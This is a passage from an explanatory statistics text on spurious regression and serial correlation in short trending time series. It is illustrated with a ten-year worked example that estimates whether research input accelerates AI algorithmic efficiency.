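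Kim, Lee and Newbold showed in 2004 that regressions can also be spurious when the series don't wander but keep returning to a fixed trend line. *Spurious regression under broken trend stationarity* (Noriega and Ventosa-Santaulària, 2005) describes Kim, Lee and Newbold's model, in which each series is a straight line plus errors that die away, and the errors of the two series are independent. The slope tends to the ratio of the two trends, as it does with drift, but the t statistic grows even faster, in proportion to T^1.5. Because the errors no longer accumulate, the points lie closer and closer to the line relative to the total rise as the series get longer.

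| Two unrelated series of this kind | Slope in long samples | R² in long samples | Doubling the sample multiplies t by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent observations around a fixed level | Zero | Zero | 1 |
| Random walks without drift | Never settles | Never settles | 1.4 |
| Random walks with drift | Ratio of the drifts | One | 2 |
| Trend-stationary series | Ratio of the trends | One | 2.8 |

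The levels regression is unreliable whichever kind of trend the data have, because both kinds lead to the same slope and a significant t statistic.

These results are for long samples. A decade of yearly data has only ten observations, and most published simulations start well above that. Ventosa-Santaulària tested independent trend-stationary series and found a spurious relation in 21% of cases with 50 observations and 99% with 100. Noriega and Ventosa-Santaulària simulated series whose trends also change slope partway through, and the t statistic exceeded 5 with only 25 observations.

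The jump from 21% to 99% suggests that the number of observations matters less than how far the series rise relative to their scatter. A slow trend needs many years to stand out from the noise, but algorithmic efficiency may double every year and so needs very few. In a trend-stationary version of the worked example, input rises by 0.6 doublings a year with an independent error of 0.3, and efficiency rises by 1.0 with an independent error of 0.5. With ten observations, a typical regression has an R² of about 0.95 and a t statistic of about 12, five times the threshold of 2.31. The analyst would find a "highly significant" effect almost every time.

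The slope could be close to zero only if efficiency had hardly grown, so rejecting zero merely confirms that both series went up.

### If theory supplies the cause

Economists who calculate r from growth rates know that trends correlate, but they can argue that spurious regression is a danger only for people looking for unknown relations. On this view, nobody needs a regression to learn that research causes better algorithms, because people write the algorithms. Economic theory supplies the causal claim and the form of the law, so analysts use the data only to estimate the size of a ratio.

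This argument has some merit. Erdil and colleagues note that Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who made the method popular, take the ratio of growth rates directly, without inferring a cause from a correlation. Ventosa-Santaulària reports a related argument from Phillips, who later held that a regression between independent trending series can be a legitimate description of how they behaved. As a description, the figure of 1.67 is correct, because efficiency in the worked example did double 1.67 times for each doubling of research input.

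Using the description as an estimate of r is a problem because the no-input model yields the same ratio, and about the same slope, t statistic and R² in the levels regression. The observed ratio is equally likely whether research explains all of the progress or none of it, so it is not evidence for either.

The no-input model only has to hold over the range of the data, so it could be right even if a field with no researchers would make no progress. Progress might depend on how fast companies build larger computers, for instance, while the size of the research staff beyond some minimum makes little difference. The assumption is also familiar in economics, since, as Erdil and colleagues point out, setting both λ and β to zero gives the standard model in which technology improves at a steady rate for reasons outside the model.

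Even if we grant that λ is above zero, neither theory nor the ratio determines its size, and the forecasts depend on it. With r at 1.67, a hundredfold increase in research input immediately makes progress 100 times as fast if λ is 1, but only 1.6 times as fast if λ is 0.1.

Other causes alter r itself. Let the growth rate of efficiency also depend on experimental compute C, with an exponent μ, and let compute grow at the constant rate g_C. Balanced growth then requires

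β · g_A = λ · g_I + μ · g_C

and therefore r = λ/β = (g_A − (μ/β) · g_C) / g_I

If compute accounts for half of the yearly doubling in the worked example, r is (1.0 − 0.5)/0.6, or 0.83. That is below the threshold of one and outside the regression's interval of 1.49 to 1.89, even though the data are the same. If compute accounts for all of the doubling, r is zero. The plain ratio is correct only if nothing other than research input raised efficiency.

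Researchers also have to choose the measure of input on theoretical grounds, because a close fit doesn't show which measure is right. If spending that doubles every year replaces the headcount in the worked example, the ratio is 1.0. With a broad count of computer scientists that grows by 0.3 doublings a year, it is 3.3. Any of these series would fit efficiency closely as long as it rose steadily. Bloom and his co-authors faced this problem with the price of light, for which good long-run data exist. They did not know how to build a research series that covered electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, all of which had helped lower the price. They left the case out and, as Erdil and colleagues quote them, reported those in which they "felt most confident".

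A referee put a version of this defence to Granger and Newbold. They accepted that a well-founded theory offers some protection, but observed that with a very high R² "one is forced to rely on the correctness of the underlying theory", because the data cannot be used to test whether further variables matter. They added that a theory about levels normally implies an equivalent one about changes, so an analyst who believes the theory loses nothing by checking both.

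Even if the causal claim and balanced growth both hold, the regression's interval is too narrow. Its standard error of 0.086 assumes that the ten errors are independent, but in the worked example the residuals keep the same sign for three or four years at a time. A better starting point is the uncertainty in the two growth rates. If yearly changes vary independently around constant averages, nine of them give a standard error of 0.09 for efficiency growth and 0.06 for input growth. The ratio of 1.67 then has a standard error of about 0.24, almost three times the regression's, and a 95% interval of roughly 1.1 to 2.2. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the changes in input are serially correlated.

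## Test the residuals for serial correlation and correct the standard errors

The residuals in the worked example are positive for three years, negative for three years and positive for four. How much such runs widen the true standard error depends on how persistent both the errors and research input are.

The estimated slope misses the true slope by

Σ(d · ε) / Σd²

where d is input's deviation from its mean in a given year and ε is that year's error. When the errors are independent, the products d · ε partly cancel. If efficiency stays above the true line for three years while input is also above its mean, all three products push the slope upward, and the usual formula ignores this.

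We can calculate the size of the effect if input and error both follow a *first-order autoregression*, in which each value keeps a fixed fraction of the previous year's deviation and adds a new shock. Call the fractions ρx for input and ρe for the error. Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *HAR Inference*, note that if the two series are independent, their product has the correlations of an autoregression with coefficient ρx · ρe. Products k years apart therefore have a correlation of (ρx · ρe)^k. Adding up these correlations for all k, once for earlier and once for later years, multiplies the variance of the slope by

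1 + 2[ρx·ρe + (ρx·ρe)² + …] = (1 + ρx·ρe) / (1 − ρx·ρe)

If either series has no serial correlation, the factor is one and the usual standard error is correct. A series that climbs steadily for a decade is below its mean in nearly every earlier year and above it in nearly every later one, so ρx is close to one and the factor approaches (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), where ρ is now the error's own autocorrelation coefficient. If ρ is 0.5, the variance triples, slightly more than the 2.6-fold increase for a simple average of ten such errors.

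### Durbin-Watson and Breusch-Godfrey

| Year | Residual e | Input minus its mean, d | Product d·e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −2.84 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 0.36 | −2.34 | −0.84 |
| 2 | 0.17 | −1.64 | −0.28 |
| 3 | −0.55 | −0.74 | 0.41 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| 5 | −0.32 | 0.66 | −0.21 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 1.06 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 1.86 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 0.07 | 2.56 | 0.18 |

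The *Durbin-Watson statistic* is the sum of the squared year-to-year changes in the residual, divided by the sum of the squared residuals. It is roughly 2(1 − ρ̂), where ρ̂ is the correlation between neighbouring residuals, so it is near 2 without serial correlation and near 0 when each residual is almost equal to the previous one. Here it is 1.50/1.78 = 0.84.

The exact critical value depends on the values of the explanatory variable, so printed tables give two bounds that hold for any values. A statistic below the lower bound indicates positive serial correlation, one above the upper bound gives no evidence of it, and one in between is inconclusive. White and Savin (1977), in *The Durbin-Watson Test for Serial Correlation with Extreme Sample Sizes*, extended the tables to samples as small as six. The table in *Estadístico de Durbin-Watson* gives 5% bounds of 0.879 and 1.320 for ten observations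 and one explanatory variable. The statistic in the worked example is just below the lower bound, which indicates positive serial correlation.

The *Breusch-Godfrey test* regresses the residuals on the explanatory variable and the previous year's residuals, then multiplies the R² by the number of observations. Unlike Durbin-Watson, it can include several lags at once, and it remains valid in large samples when last year's efficiency is one of the explanatory variables. With one lag, and a zero in place of the missing residual before year 0, R² is 0.32 and the statistic is 3.2. This is below the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the test does not reject independence (p is about 0.07). The result differs from Durbin-Watson's partly because Durbin-Watson is used here to test only for positive correlation, while Breusch-Godfrey tests for correlation of either sign.

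With so few observations, passing the second test alone is almost no evidence that the errors are independent. In *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021) simulated series of 6 to 100 points with known serial correlation. Below twelve points, the Durbin-Watson test never detected it, even when the true coefficient was 0.8, and was inconclusive more than three quarters of the time. With 24 points and a coefficient of 0.8, it detected the correlation in only 26% of series. Their regressions had three explanatory variables, so with ten observations the test is inconclusive for any statistic between 0.525 and 2.016. The test is more likely to detect serial correlation in a regression with one variable. Still, for two annual series from a fast-growing field, serial correlation is a more sensible starting assumption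 than independence, whatever the test result.

### The estimated correlation is too low

The correlation between neighbouring residuals in the worked example is 0.56. This is probably an underestimate, because least squares forces the residuals to sum to zero and to have no correlation with input. If the true errors drifted upward for the whole decade, the fitted line would tilt to follow them, and the residuals would show only the remaining variation. Turner and colleagues found that every method they tried underestimated serial correlation in short series, often so badly that the estimate was negative when the true value was positive.

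For a series measured around its own mean, a standard approximation puts the bias at −(1 + 3ρ)/n. With ten observations and an estimate of 0.56,

0.56 = ρ − (1 + 3ρ)/10, and therefore ρ = 0.66/0.7, or about 0.94

Even this correction may be too small. Regressing on a steadily rising input is nearly the same as also removing a linear trend, which makes the approximate bias −(2 + 4ρ)/n. An estimate of 0.56 would then imply a true value of about 1.27, but errors that return to the line must have a value below one. The approximation is poor this close to one, but an estimate of 0.56 is clearly compatible with a unit root in the errors. Sampling noise adds roughly 0.3 of uncertainty in either direction.

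The corrected standard error depends heavily on which value of ρ we believe. To correct it, we multiply the reported 0.086 by the square root of (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.56, the ratio is 3.5 and the standard error rises to 0.16. If ρ is 0.94, the ratio is 32 and the standard error rises to about 0.5. The t statistic against the threshold of one falls from 8 in the original regression to 4.3 with the lower ρ and 1.4 with the higher.

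A factor of 32 also implies that ten observations are worth a third of one observation, which shows that the formula no longer applies. It assumes a sample much longer than the memory of the errors. For a known ρ, we can instead calculate the variance from the ten values of input:

Var(b) = σ² · Σ Σ d_s · d_t · ρ^|s−t| / (Σd²)²

with σ², the variance of the errors, estimated from the residuals after allowing for how much the fitted line has shrunk them. This gives a standard error of 0.15 for ρ = 0.56, 0.27 for ρ = 0.94 and 0.30 for a random walk. The figures at the upper end are lower than 0.5 because very persistent errors share a large common part over ten years, which the intercept absorbs. A fair summary is that the true standard error is two to three and a half times the reported one. But nobody analysing real data knows ρ, and the figures leave out the uncertainty about it.

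### Newey-West makes it worse

Most software offers heteroskedasticity and autocorrelation consistent (*HAC*) standard errors. These leave the slope unchanged and re-estimate its variance from the products d · e, without assuming that the errors follow an autoregression or have equal variance. The usual version, Newey and West's, sums the squares of these products, then adds the products of terms up to L lags apart, with a weight that declines with the lag l as 1 − l/(L + 1).

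A common rule sets L to the integer part of the fourth root of the sample size, which is 1 for ten observations. From the last column of the residual table:

Sum of squared products: 2.09

Sum of products of neighbouring terms: 1.10, with weight 1/2, counted twice

Total: 2.09 + 2 · ½ · 1.10 = 3.20

Standard error: √3.20 / 30.20 = 0.059

The correction for serial correlation therefore reduced the standard error by almost a third, from 0.086 to 0.059. Some programs, like the formula in *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings* (2026), also multiply the variance by n/(n − k), where k is the number of coefficients. Here that factor is 10/8, which raises the standard error to 0.066, still below the uncorrected 0.086.

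This happens for two reasons, the first of which is unequal variance. The usual formula in effect gives every year the same error variance, and its total corresponding to 3.20 would be 6.70. Newey-West uses each year's own residual. The largest, −0.90 in year 4, falls where input is almost at its mean, so it is multiplied by 0.06 and adds almost nothing. At the two ends, where d is large, the residuals are small, partly because points at the ends pull the line towards themselves. The sum of squared products is therefore only 2.09, and the one-lag term is far too small to make up the difference.

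Adding lags doesn't help much, because least squares forces the ten products d · e to sum to zero. Their covariances at all lags, added without weights, therefore also sum to zero, so any positive covariance at short lags must be offset by negative ones at longer lags. *Multiple-group (Controlled) Interrupted Time Series Analysis with Higher-Order Autoregressive Errors* (2026) sets the number of lags to 4(T/100)^(2/9), rounded down, which gives two lags for ten observations and a standard error of 0.061. The highest standard error that any number of lags gives for these data is 0.064, or 0.072 with the small-sample factor.

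As in the worked example, Turner and colleagues found that Newey-West standard errors were further below the true ones than ordinary standard errors were in short series. In long series, they were only slightly better than ordinary ones. A paper that reports Newey-West standard errors for ten yearly observations therefore probably has narrower intervals than it would with ordinary standard errors.

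### Cochrane-Orcutt and Prais-Winsten

Another approach is to transform the data so that the errors become independent. If each error keeps a fraction ρ of the previous one, then subtracting ρ times last year's equation from this year's leaves only the new shock:

y_t − ρ·y_(t−1) = a(1 − ρ) + b(x_t − ρ·x_(t−1)) + new shock

Regressing the transformed efficiency on the transformed input then gives valid standard errors, provided that ρ is known. In practice, analysts estimate ρ from the residuals, transform the data, rerun the regression, and often repeat these steps until the estimate of ρ settles. Econometricians call this *feasible generalized least squares*. The Cochrane-Orcutt version drops the first year because it has no predecessor. The Prais-Winsten version keeps that year and multiplies its values by √(1 − ρ²), so that its error has the same variance as the others (Bottomley, Ooko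 and colleagues, 2023, *In praise of Prais‐Winsten*).

Keeping one extra observation out of ten sounds like a detail, but when the series trend it can decide the result. These are the slopes for the worked example, with standard errors in brackets:

| Method | ρ = 0.56, as estimated | ρ = 0.94, after the bias correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cochrane-Orcutt | 1.70 (0.21) | 0.07 (0.62) |
| Prais-Winsten | 1.65 (0.11) | 1.56 (0.20) |

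At ρ = 0.94, the transformation turns both series into roughly yearly changes. The free intercept in Cochrane-Orcutt absorbs the average growth of efficiency, so the slope depends on whether efficiency grew faster in the years when input grew faster, which it did not in this example. In the Prais-Winsten regression, the first observation fixes the level at which the line starts. The intercept can then no longer account for nine doublings of growth, so the input term has to, and the slope returns to roughly the ratio of the growth rates.

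Econometric studies clearly favor Prais-Winsten. In *Estimating the autocorrelated error model with trended data*, Park and Mitchell (1978) compared seven estimators in samples of 20 and 50 with a trending explanatory variable and advised against Cochrane-Orcutt altogether. In *Estimating the autocorrelated error model with trended data: further results* (1979), they found that estimators keeping the first observation are much more efficient. *Estimating deterministic trends in the presence of serially correlated errors* (1997) finds the same ranking for the slope of a plain time trend.

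This advice assumes that the equation is right and that the goal is to estimate its slope as precisely as possible. If input is the only thing that makes efficiency trend, the shared trend is the best evidence about the slope, and removing it wastes information. But when the question is whether input has any effect, Prais-Winsten's precision depends on the assumption in dispute. The gap between 0.07 and 1.56 shows that nearly all of the apparent effect comes from the trend.

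Neither method produces reliable standard errors. Park and Mitchell found that all the feasible estimators seriously understated them, and recommended much stricter significance levels. The standard errors are too small because the estimate of ρ is too low, so the transformation removes too little correlation, and because the standard formula treats that estimate as the true value.

### Wider critical values

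A HAC standard error estimated from a few observations is very uncertain, but the usual procedure compares the t statistic with 1.96, as if the standard error were exact. Kiefer and Vogelsang (2005) treat the number of lags as a fixed proportion of the sample, called b, instead of letting that proportion become negligible as the sample grows. The resulting *fixed-b critical values* account for the noise in the standard error, and they rise with b. For Newey-West they are about 3.5 when b is one half and 4.8 when b is one.

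Lazarus and colleagues turned this theory into practical rules. They argue for using more lags than textbooks recommend, with a truncation parameter S of 1.3 times the square root of the sample size, and for using fixed-b critical values. Their alternative, the *equal-weighted cosine test*, compares the products d · e with slow cosine waves that span the sample. The squared size of each match estimates the slow variation in the products, and the average of these squares gives the variance. The test is easy to use because it needs only 0.4 · T^(2/3) waves and an ordinary t distribution with the same number of degrees of freedom.

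In their simulations with 200 observations, the textbook version of Newey-West found a nonexistent effect 18.0% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, when the product of input and error had a persistence of 0.7. Their Newey-West rule reduced that rate to 10.8%, and the cosine test reduced it to 9.7%.

For ten observations, the first rule gives S = 5, which means four lags because the weight at lag five is zero. The second rule gives a single cosine wave.

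| Method, worked example | Standard error | Critical value | 95% interval for the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0.086 | 2.31 | 1.49 to 1.89 |
| Newey-West, one lag | 0.059 | 1.96 | 1.58 to 1.81 |
| Newey-West, S = 5, fixed-b | 0.064 | 3.5 | 1.47 to 1.91 |
| Newey-West, S = 10, fixed-b | 0.054 | 4.8 | 1.43 to 1.95 |
| Cosine test, one wave | 0.116 | 12.7 | 0.2 to 3.2 |

The fixed-b critical values do little more than correct the error that Newey-West introduced. Only the cosine test gives a much wider interval, because it estimates the variance from a single squared number and so has one degree of freedom. That interval extends well below and well above one, the threshold for self-acceleration, so on this evidence research might be far from the threshold in either direction.

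Even the cosine interval may be too narrow, because research input is highly persistent. Lazarus and colleagues designed their rules for a persistence of at most 0.7 and state that the rules do not cover highly persistent explanatory variables. In Dou (2024), the number of cosine waves and the critical value depend on the largest persistence that the analyst is willing to assume. With ten observations, that assumption largely determines the width of the interval.

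In 2014, Ulrich Müller proposed a test that keeps the false positive rate near 5% at every level of persistence in the errors, even arbitrarily close to one. Sun (2014), in *Comment on "HAC Corrections for Strongly Autocorrelated Time Series"*, compared it with Newey-West using full bandwidth (b = 1) and fixed-b critical values, in samples of 200. The second column of the table below gives the equivalent persistence for ten yearly observations, which is the original value raised to the twentieth power because ten observations covering the same period as 200 are twenty times as far apart.

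| Persistence, 200 observations | Rough equivalent, ten observations | False positives, full-bandwidth fixed-b | False positives, Müller's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.00 | 5.8% | 4.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 8.4% | 4.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 33.3% | 4.5% |

The worked example's estimate of 0.56 is between the last two rows of the table, and the corrected value of 0.94 is beyond the last row. The full-bandwidth method is a fair choice here because, according to *Theory of Evolutionary Spectra for Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Inference* (2021), it generally produces the fewest false positives of the existing methods when the data are stationary.

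Sun lists several drawbacks of Müller's test. It often has less power than the alternatives, because it is designed to be valid for every possible degree of persistence, however unlikely. It is also unfamiliar, takes a lot of computation, and was built for estimating a mean, as were the tests in the table. It can still produce too many false positives when the error is an autoregression plus independent noise. Efficiency data probably look like that, since real progress wanders and each benchmark score adds its own measurement error.

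Better formulas are unlikely to remove the conflict between false positives and power. In *On Size and Power of Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Tests*, Preinerstorfer and Pötscher (2013) proved that if the errors may have any degree of stationary persistence, then for almost any explanatory variables, either the false-positive rate of a corrected test can reach 100% in the worst case or its power can fall to zero. The theorem covers feasible generalized least squares as well as HAC methods. They also found an adjustment that prevents the excess false positives in many cases, but an analyst has to check whether it applies to the explanatory variables being used.

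### Error rates in the smallest simulated samples

Nearly all of these results come from samples many times longer than any series on AI research. For short ones, the best simulations come from medicine, where researchers use *interrupted time series* to see whether an outcome shifted after, say, the introduction of a vaccine. Bottomley and colleagues simulated such series under twenty patterns of serial correlation. In their samples of 20 and 50, a 95% interval should miss the true effect 5% of the time. The average rates were much higher:

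| Method | Share of 95% intervals that missed, samples of 20 and 50 |
|---|---|
| Prais-Winsten | 12.0% |
| Ordinary least squares, uncorrected | 15.7% |
| Error model chosen by a statistical criterion | 19.2% |
| Newey-West | 25.7% |
| The true error model, fitted by maximum likelihood | 34.8% |

The correct model gave the worst intervals because it has three correlation parameters, and estimating them from so few points makes the standard error too low and very variable. Prais-Winsten did best because it estimates only one. A more elaborate method, restricted maximum likelihood with adjusted degrees of freedom, largely solved the problem in longer series, but Turner and colleagues report that it failed to converge in about 30% of series with fewer than twelve points.

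For series that short, both groups recommend ordinary least squares with no correction, because they found that the corrections do more harm than good when ρ is so badly estimated. The uncorrected intervals are still too narrow whenever the errors are positively correlated, so the reported standard error is not reliable either. Someone with ten yearly observations can estimate the slope by ordinary least squares and then report how its standard error changes over a range of assumed values of ρ, as in the calculation that gave 0.15 to 0.30.

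### Clustering by firm

An analyst with data on several AI companies could try to avoid estimating ρ by using *cluster-robust standard errors*, which allow any pattern of correlation within a company over time. The method adds up the products d · e for each company and treats the totals as independent draws, so the relevant sample size is the number of companies.

One published data set on AI laboratories covers four companies, so the variance is estimated from only four totals. In a regression with a common intercept, these totals must sum to zero, so only three can vary freely. The method assumes many clusters, and with so few the standard error is noisy and tends to be too small. A company whose input grew much faster than the others' can dominate the standard error. Using a t distribution with three degrees of freedom raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.18, but this helps only if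 the companies are similar.

Clustering by firm also requires the companies to be independent of one another, but they share yearly shocks, as language models from the same year do. If a new training method lifts all four above the line at once, clustering by firm counts it as four independent events. Clustering by year allows for shared shocks but assumes that they vanish by the next year, so it again ignores serial correlation.

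The *wild cluster bootstrap* can improve the first of these weaknesses, the small number of totals. To test whether research input has no effect, the analyst:

1. fits the regression with the slope fixed at zero and keeps the residuals;
2. multiplies all of a company's residuals by +1 or all of them by −1, at random;
3. adds them back to the fitted values to make an artificial data set, and calculates the t statistic for the slope;
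4. repeats this and compares the actual t statistic with the artificial ones.

Each company's residuals keep their order, so the artificial data have the same serial correlation as the real data. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) reports that this bootstrap sometimes works remarkably well even with very few clusters, but tends to perform worse as the clusters become fewer and more unequal. It also notes that G clusters allow only 2^G sign patterns, which is 16 for four companies. Reversing every sign leaves the size of the t statistic unchanged, so at least two of the 16 patterns always match the actual result. If we count ties, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/16, or 0.125. No result from four companies could then be significant at the 5% level, and we would need at least six companies to get below it. Drawing the multipliers from more than two values makes smaller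 p-values possible, but the evidence still comes from only four companies.

Theory supports the bootstrap only under narrow conditions. *Randomization Inference* (2024) describes an analysis by Canay and colleagues, apparently the only one for a fixed, small number of clusters. It shows that the bootstrap requires the explanatory variables to have a similar distribution in every cluster. A company that has existed for twelve years and one that has existed for four do not meet that condition. The bootstrap also cannot handle shocks shared across companies. It flips signs separately for each company, so the artificial data lose the correlation created by years in which all companies did well. It is still worth running on a small panel, mainly because a large p-value would show that a conventional result depends on treating four companies as many.

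### Errors that return to the line and errors that do not

All of these corrections assume that the errors are stationary, so that after a shock, efficiency eventually returns to the line that links it to research input. The correlation between errors then falls toward zero as they get further apart in time, the factor (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) is finite, and the interval can in principle be corrected. With ten observations, the corrected interval will be wide, and its width will depend on an assumed ρ. Even a correct interval shows only how precisely we know the ratio of the trends, and the no-input model can produce the same ratio.

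If the errors have a unit root, ρ is one and the factor's denominator is zero. The regression is then spurious in Granger and Newbold's sense, and a HAC estimator has no finite long-run variance to estimate. The standard error of 0.30 for random-walk errors in the worked example does not make the regression reliable, because it rests on the assumption that input is the only source of drift in efficiency, and nothing in the residuals supports that.

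The two cases call for different remedies, but ten residuals with an estimated correlation of 0.56, or 0.94 or more after correction, are consistent with both. Unit-root tests on the residuals have little power in samples this small. *Estimating Deterministic Trends in the Presence of Serially Correlated Errors* therefore recommends approximations that treat ρ as close to one without deciding whether it equals one, and builds intervals for a growth rate that allow for the uncertainty about ρ. Someone who needs only g_A can use these intervals, but estimating the effect of research requires variation other than the shared trend.

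## Remove the trend with a time term or by differencing

An analyst can remove the steady trend that input and efficiency share by adding the date to the regression as a second explanatory variable, or by replacing each series with its yearly changes. Either method also removes nearly all the variation in ten observations, so the estimate is less misleading but far less precise.

### A time term

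With a time term, the regression becomes

y = a + b·x + c·t + error

where t is the year and c is the yearly gain in efficiency at constant input. In the early 1930s, some statisticians thought that this method preserved the long-run relation between two trending series. They contrasted it with the older practice of fitting a trend line to each series and comparing the departures, which they thought destroyed that relation. Frisch and Waugh (1933), in *Partial Time Regressions as Compared with Individual Trends*, proved that the two methods always give the same slope b. The lecture notes *Partial Regression and Correlation* call the procedure "double residual regression". In Frisch and Waugh's own example of seven observations, the slope is −1.24 without a time term and +0.48 by either method.

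Only departures from trend therefore determine b. In the worked example they are small:

| Year | Input minus its trend | Efficiency minus its trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.14 | 0.04 |
| 1 | −0.24 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.36 | −0.28 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 7 | −0.14 | 0.22 |
| 8 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| 9 | −0.14 | −0.24 |

The products of the two columns add up to 0.08 and the squares of the first column add up to 0.504, so the slope is 0.08/0.504, or 0.16, instead of 1.69. Its standard error is 0.40, and the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 1.1. Over the ten years, input was below its trend line, then above it, then below it again, so the estimate depends entirely on one episode of fast and then slow hiring.

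The standard error is large because the date alone explains 98.3% of the variance of input. Econometricians call such overlap between explanatory variables *collinearity*. If R² is the share of input's variance that the other explanatory variables account for, and σ² is the variance of the errors, then

Var(b) = σ² / Σ(x − mean of x)² · 1/(1 − R²)

The last factor is 1 when input is unrelated to the date. Here it is 1/(1 − 0.983), or about 60, so it multiplies the standard error by √60, or 7.7. Without this factor the standard error would be 0.05, because the time term also makes the residuals smaller.

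Efficiency grows by 1.03 doublings a year along its fitted trend. Research input grows by 0.60 doublings a year and the estimate of b is 0.16, so research contributes 0.16 · 0.60, or 0.10 doublings a year. The other 0.94 is the coefficient on time. At the upper end of the interval for b, research contributes about 0.67 doublings a year, or two thirds of the total.

If compute drove both series, the time term helps because it absorbs the effect of any cause that grew at a steady rate, even an unmeasured one. But it also absorbs the effect of research's own steady growth. Frisch and Waugh stressed that no calculation can determine how much of a straight trend in one variable comes from straight trends in others and how much from an independent effect of time. Published estimates that divide one growth rate by another, such as Tadepalli's central value of 1.07 for efficiency, rely on the information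 that the time term removes.

R² does not help in judging the result, because it is 0.99 for the regression with a time term and 0.02 for the regression on the departures from trend, although both have the same slope and residuals. Frisch and Waugh showed that such a gap indicates only whether the explained series has a pronounced trend.

A time term also assumes that efficiency keeps returning to a straight line. If efficiency is a random walk, the fitted line is partly due to chance. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, found that regressing a driftless random walk on time gives an R² of about 0.44, however long the sample. The residuals then appear to follow a cycle, and two unrelated random walks still show spurious correlation after detrending. The single swing in the worked example's input may be such an artefact.

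### Yearly changes

*Differencing* subtracts each year's equation from the next. The fixed level a disappears, the time trend becomes a constant, and the slope stays the same:

change in y = c + b · (change in x) + change in the error

The yearly changes in the worked example are uncorrelated, so the slope is 0, with a standard error of 0.55 and a 95% interval from −1.3 to 1.3. If we read the slope as r, this interval includes both no effect and the threshold of one. The nine changes are too few and too similar to one another to measure the effect of research, so the zero estimate is not evidence that research has no effect.

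The constant c has to stay in the regression. Without it, the fitted line must pass through the origin, so efficiency's average gain can only be attributed to input. In the worked example, the slope then rises back to 1.53, with a standard error of 0.22. Differencing the data but dropping the constant therefore keeps the trend, much as Prais-Winsten does by keeping the first year.

Differencing is the right step when the errors follow a random walk, because the yearly change in a random walk is just that year's new shock. Granger and Newbold recommended it for highly autocorrelated series but insisted it was not a universal cure. When the errors return to the trend line, differencing adds noise. If the errors in two neighbouring years are independent and each has variance σ², their difference has variance 2σ². Each error also enters two successive changes, once with a plus sign and once with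 a minus sign, so neighbouring changes have a correlation of −0.5. Econometricians call this *over-differencing*. It would give a Durbin-Watson statistic of about 3 for independent errors, instead of 2. The statistic in the worked example is 1.5, which is evidence against over-differencing, but weak evidence because there are only nine residuals.

Either remedy can be wrong for the data at hand, but the penalties differ. Holding the ten input values fixed, we can calculate how far the standard error from the usual formula is from the correct one, on average:

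| True errors in efficiency | Time term: multiply the reported standard error by | Yearly changes: multiply it by |
|---|---|---|
| Independent around a line | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Random walk | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Differencing when it isn't needed makes the interval too wide, but relying on a time term when differencing is needed makes it about half as wide as it should be. Differencing is therefore the safer mistake for someone worried about false discoveries. It can still produce too many of them if efficiency is a random walk plus independent measurement error, which plausibly describes benchmark data. Granger and Newbold simulated such series and found a nonexistent effect in 7% to 13% of regressions on changes, instead of the intended 5%, and in 64% to 90% of regressions on levels.

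Differencing makes errors in measuring input more damaging. Suppose that each yearly headcount is off by about 7 per cent, or 0.1 doublings, independently of the others. In levels, the headcount rises by 5.4 doublings, so this error pulls the slope towards zero by only about 0.3 per cent. The true yearly changes have a standard deviation of only about 0.19 doublings, so after differencing the same error shrinks the slope by more than a third. A small measured effect may then be due only to errors in the headcounts.

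### Growth depends on the level of input

Comparing yearly changes can mislead an analyst even when the data are perfect, because under the Jones law the growth rate of efficiency depends on how many researchers are at work, not on how many joined that year.

In a field with λ = 1 and β = 0, headcount fully determines growth. Suppose headcount is constant for five years, doubles at the end of the fifth and then stays at the new level for four more. Efficiency gains half a doubling in each of the first five years and a whole doubling in each of the last four. Headcount changes only in year five, when efficiency is still growing slowly, so the correlation between the yearly changes in headcount and efficiency is −0.3. Research can therefore cause all of the progress even when the correlation between changes is zero or negative.

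When β is above zero, the slope in changes captures part of r, and how much depends on how fast efficiency adjusts. In a field whose efficiency doubles every year, a small permanent rise in input has half of its long-run effect within the first year if β is 1, but only 7 per cent if β is 0.1. If r is 1.67, the expected slope in changes is about 0.8 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, even without noise. The interval of −1.3 to 1.3 includes both slopes.

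The logarithmic form of the law, with an error added, gives a regression that matches it:

ln(growth rate of A) = ln θ − β · ln A + λ · ln I + error

Erdil and colleagues derive a practical version that uses the average growth rate over an interval, the value of A at the start of the interval and the average input I during it. For the nine yearly intervals of the worked example, this gives λ = 0.95 (standard error 0.37) and β = 0.57 (standard error 0.21). Their ratio, 1.66, is again almost exactly the ratio of the growth rates. The t statistic for λ is 2.6, just above the usual threshold of 2.45 for nine observations and three coefficients. Taken at face value, the regression result is enough to reject the no-input model, which the yearly changes were not.

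The two explanatory variables have trends but growth rates do not, which is a possible objection to the equation. *Understanding Equation Balance in Time Series Regression* reports simulations in which regressing a stationary variable on a wandering one did not raise the risk of spurious results if the model was appropriately specified. The equation also makes sense in theory, because the trends in −β · ln A and λ · ln I cancel in balanced growth.

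The more serious problem is that ln A is the sum of past growth. Suppose the no-input model is true and efficiency grows by a constant plus random shocks. After a few years of positive shocks the level is high, and in a short sample the shocks that follow are lower on average than the ones before. The regression then shows growth slowing as A rises, which is a positive β. But growth did not slow over the decade as a whole, so the regression offsets this effect with the only other rising variable, research input, and estimates a positive λ as well.

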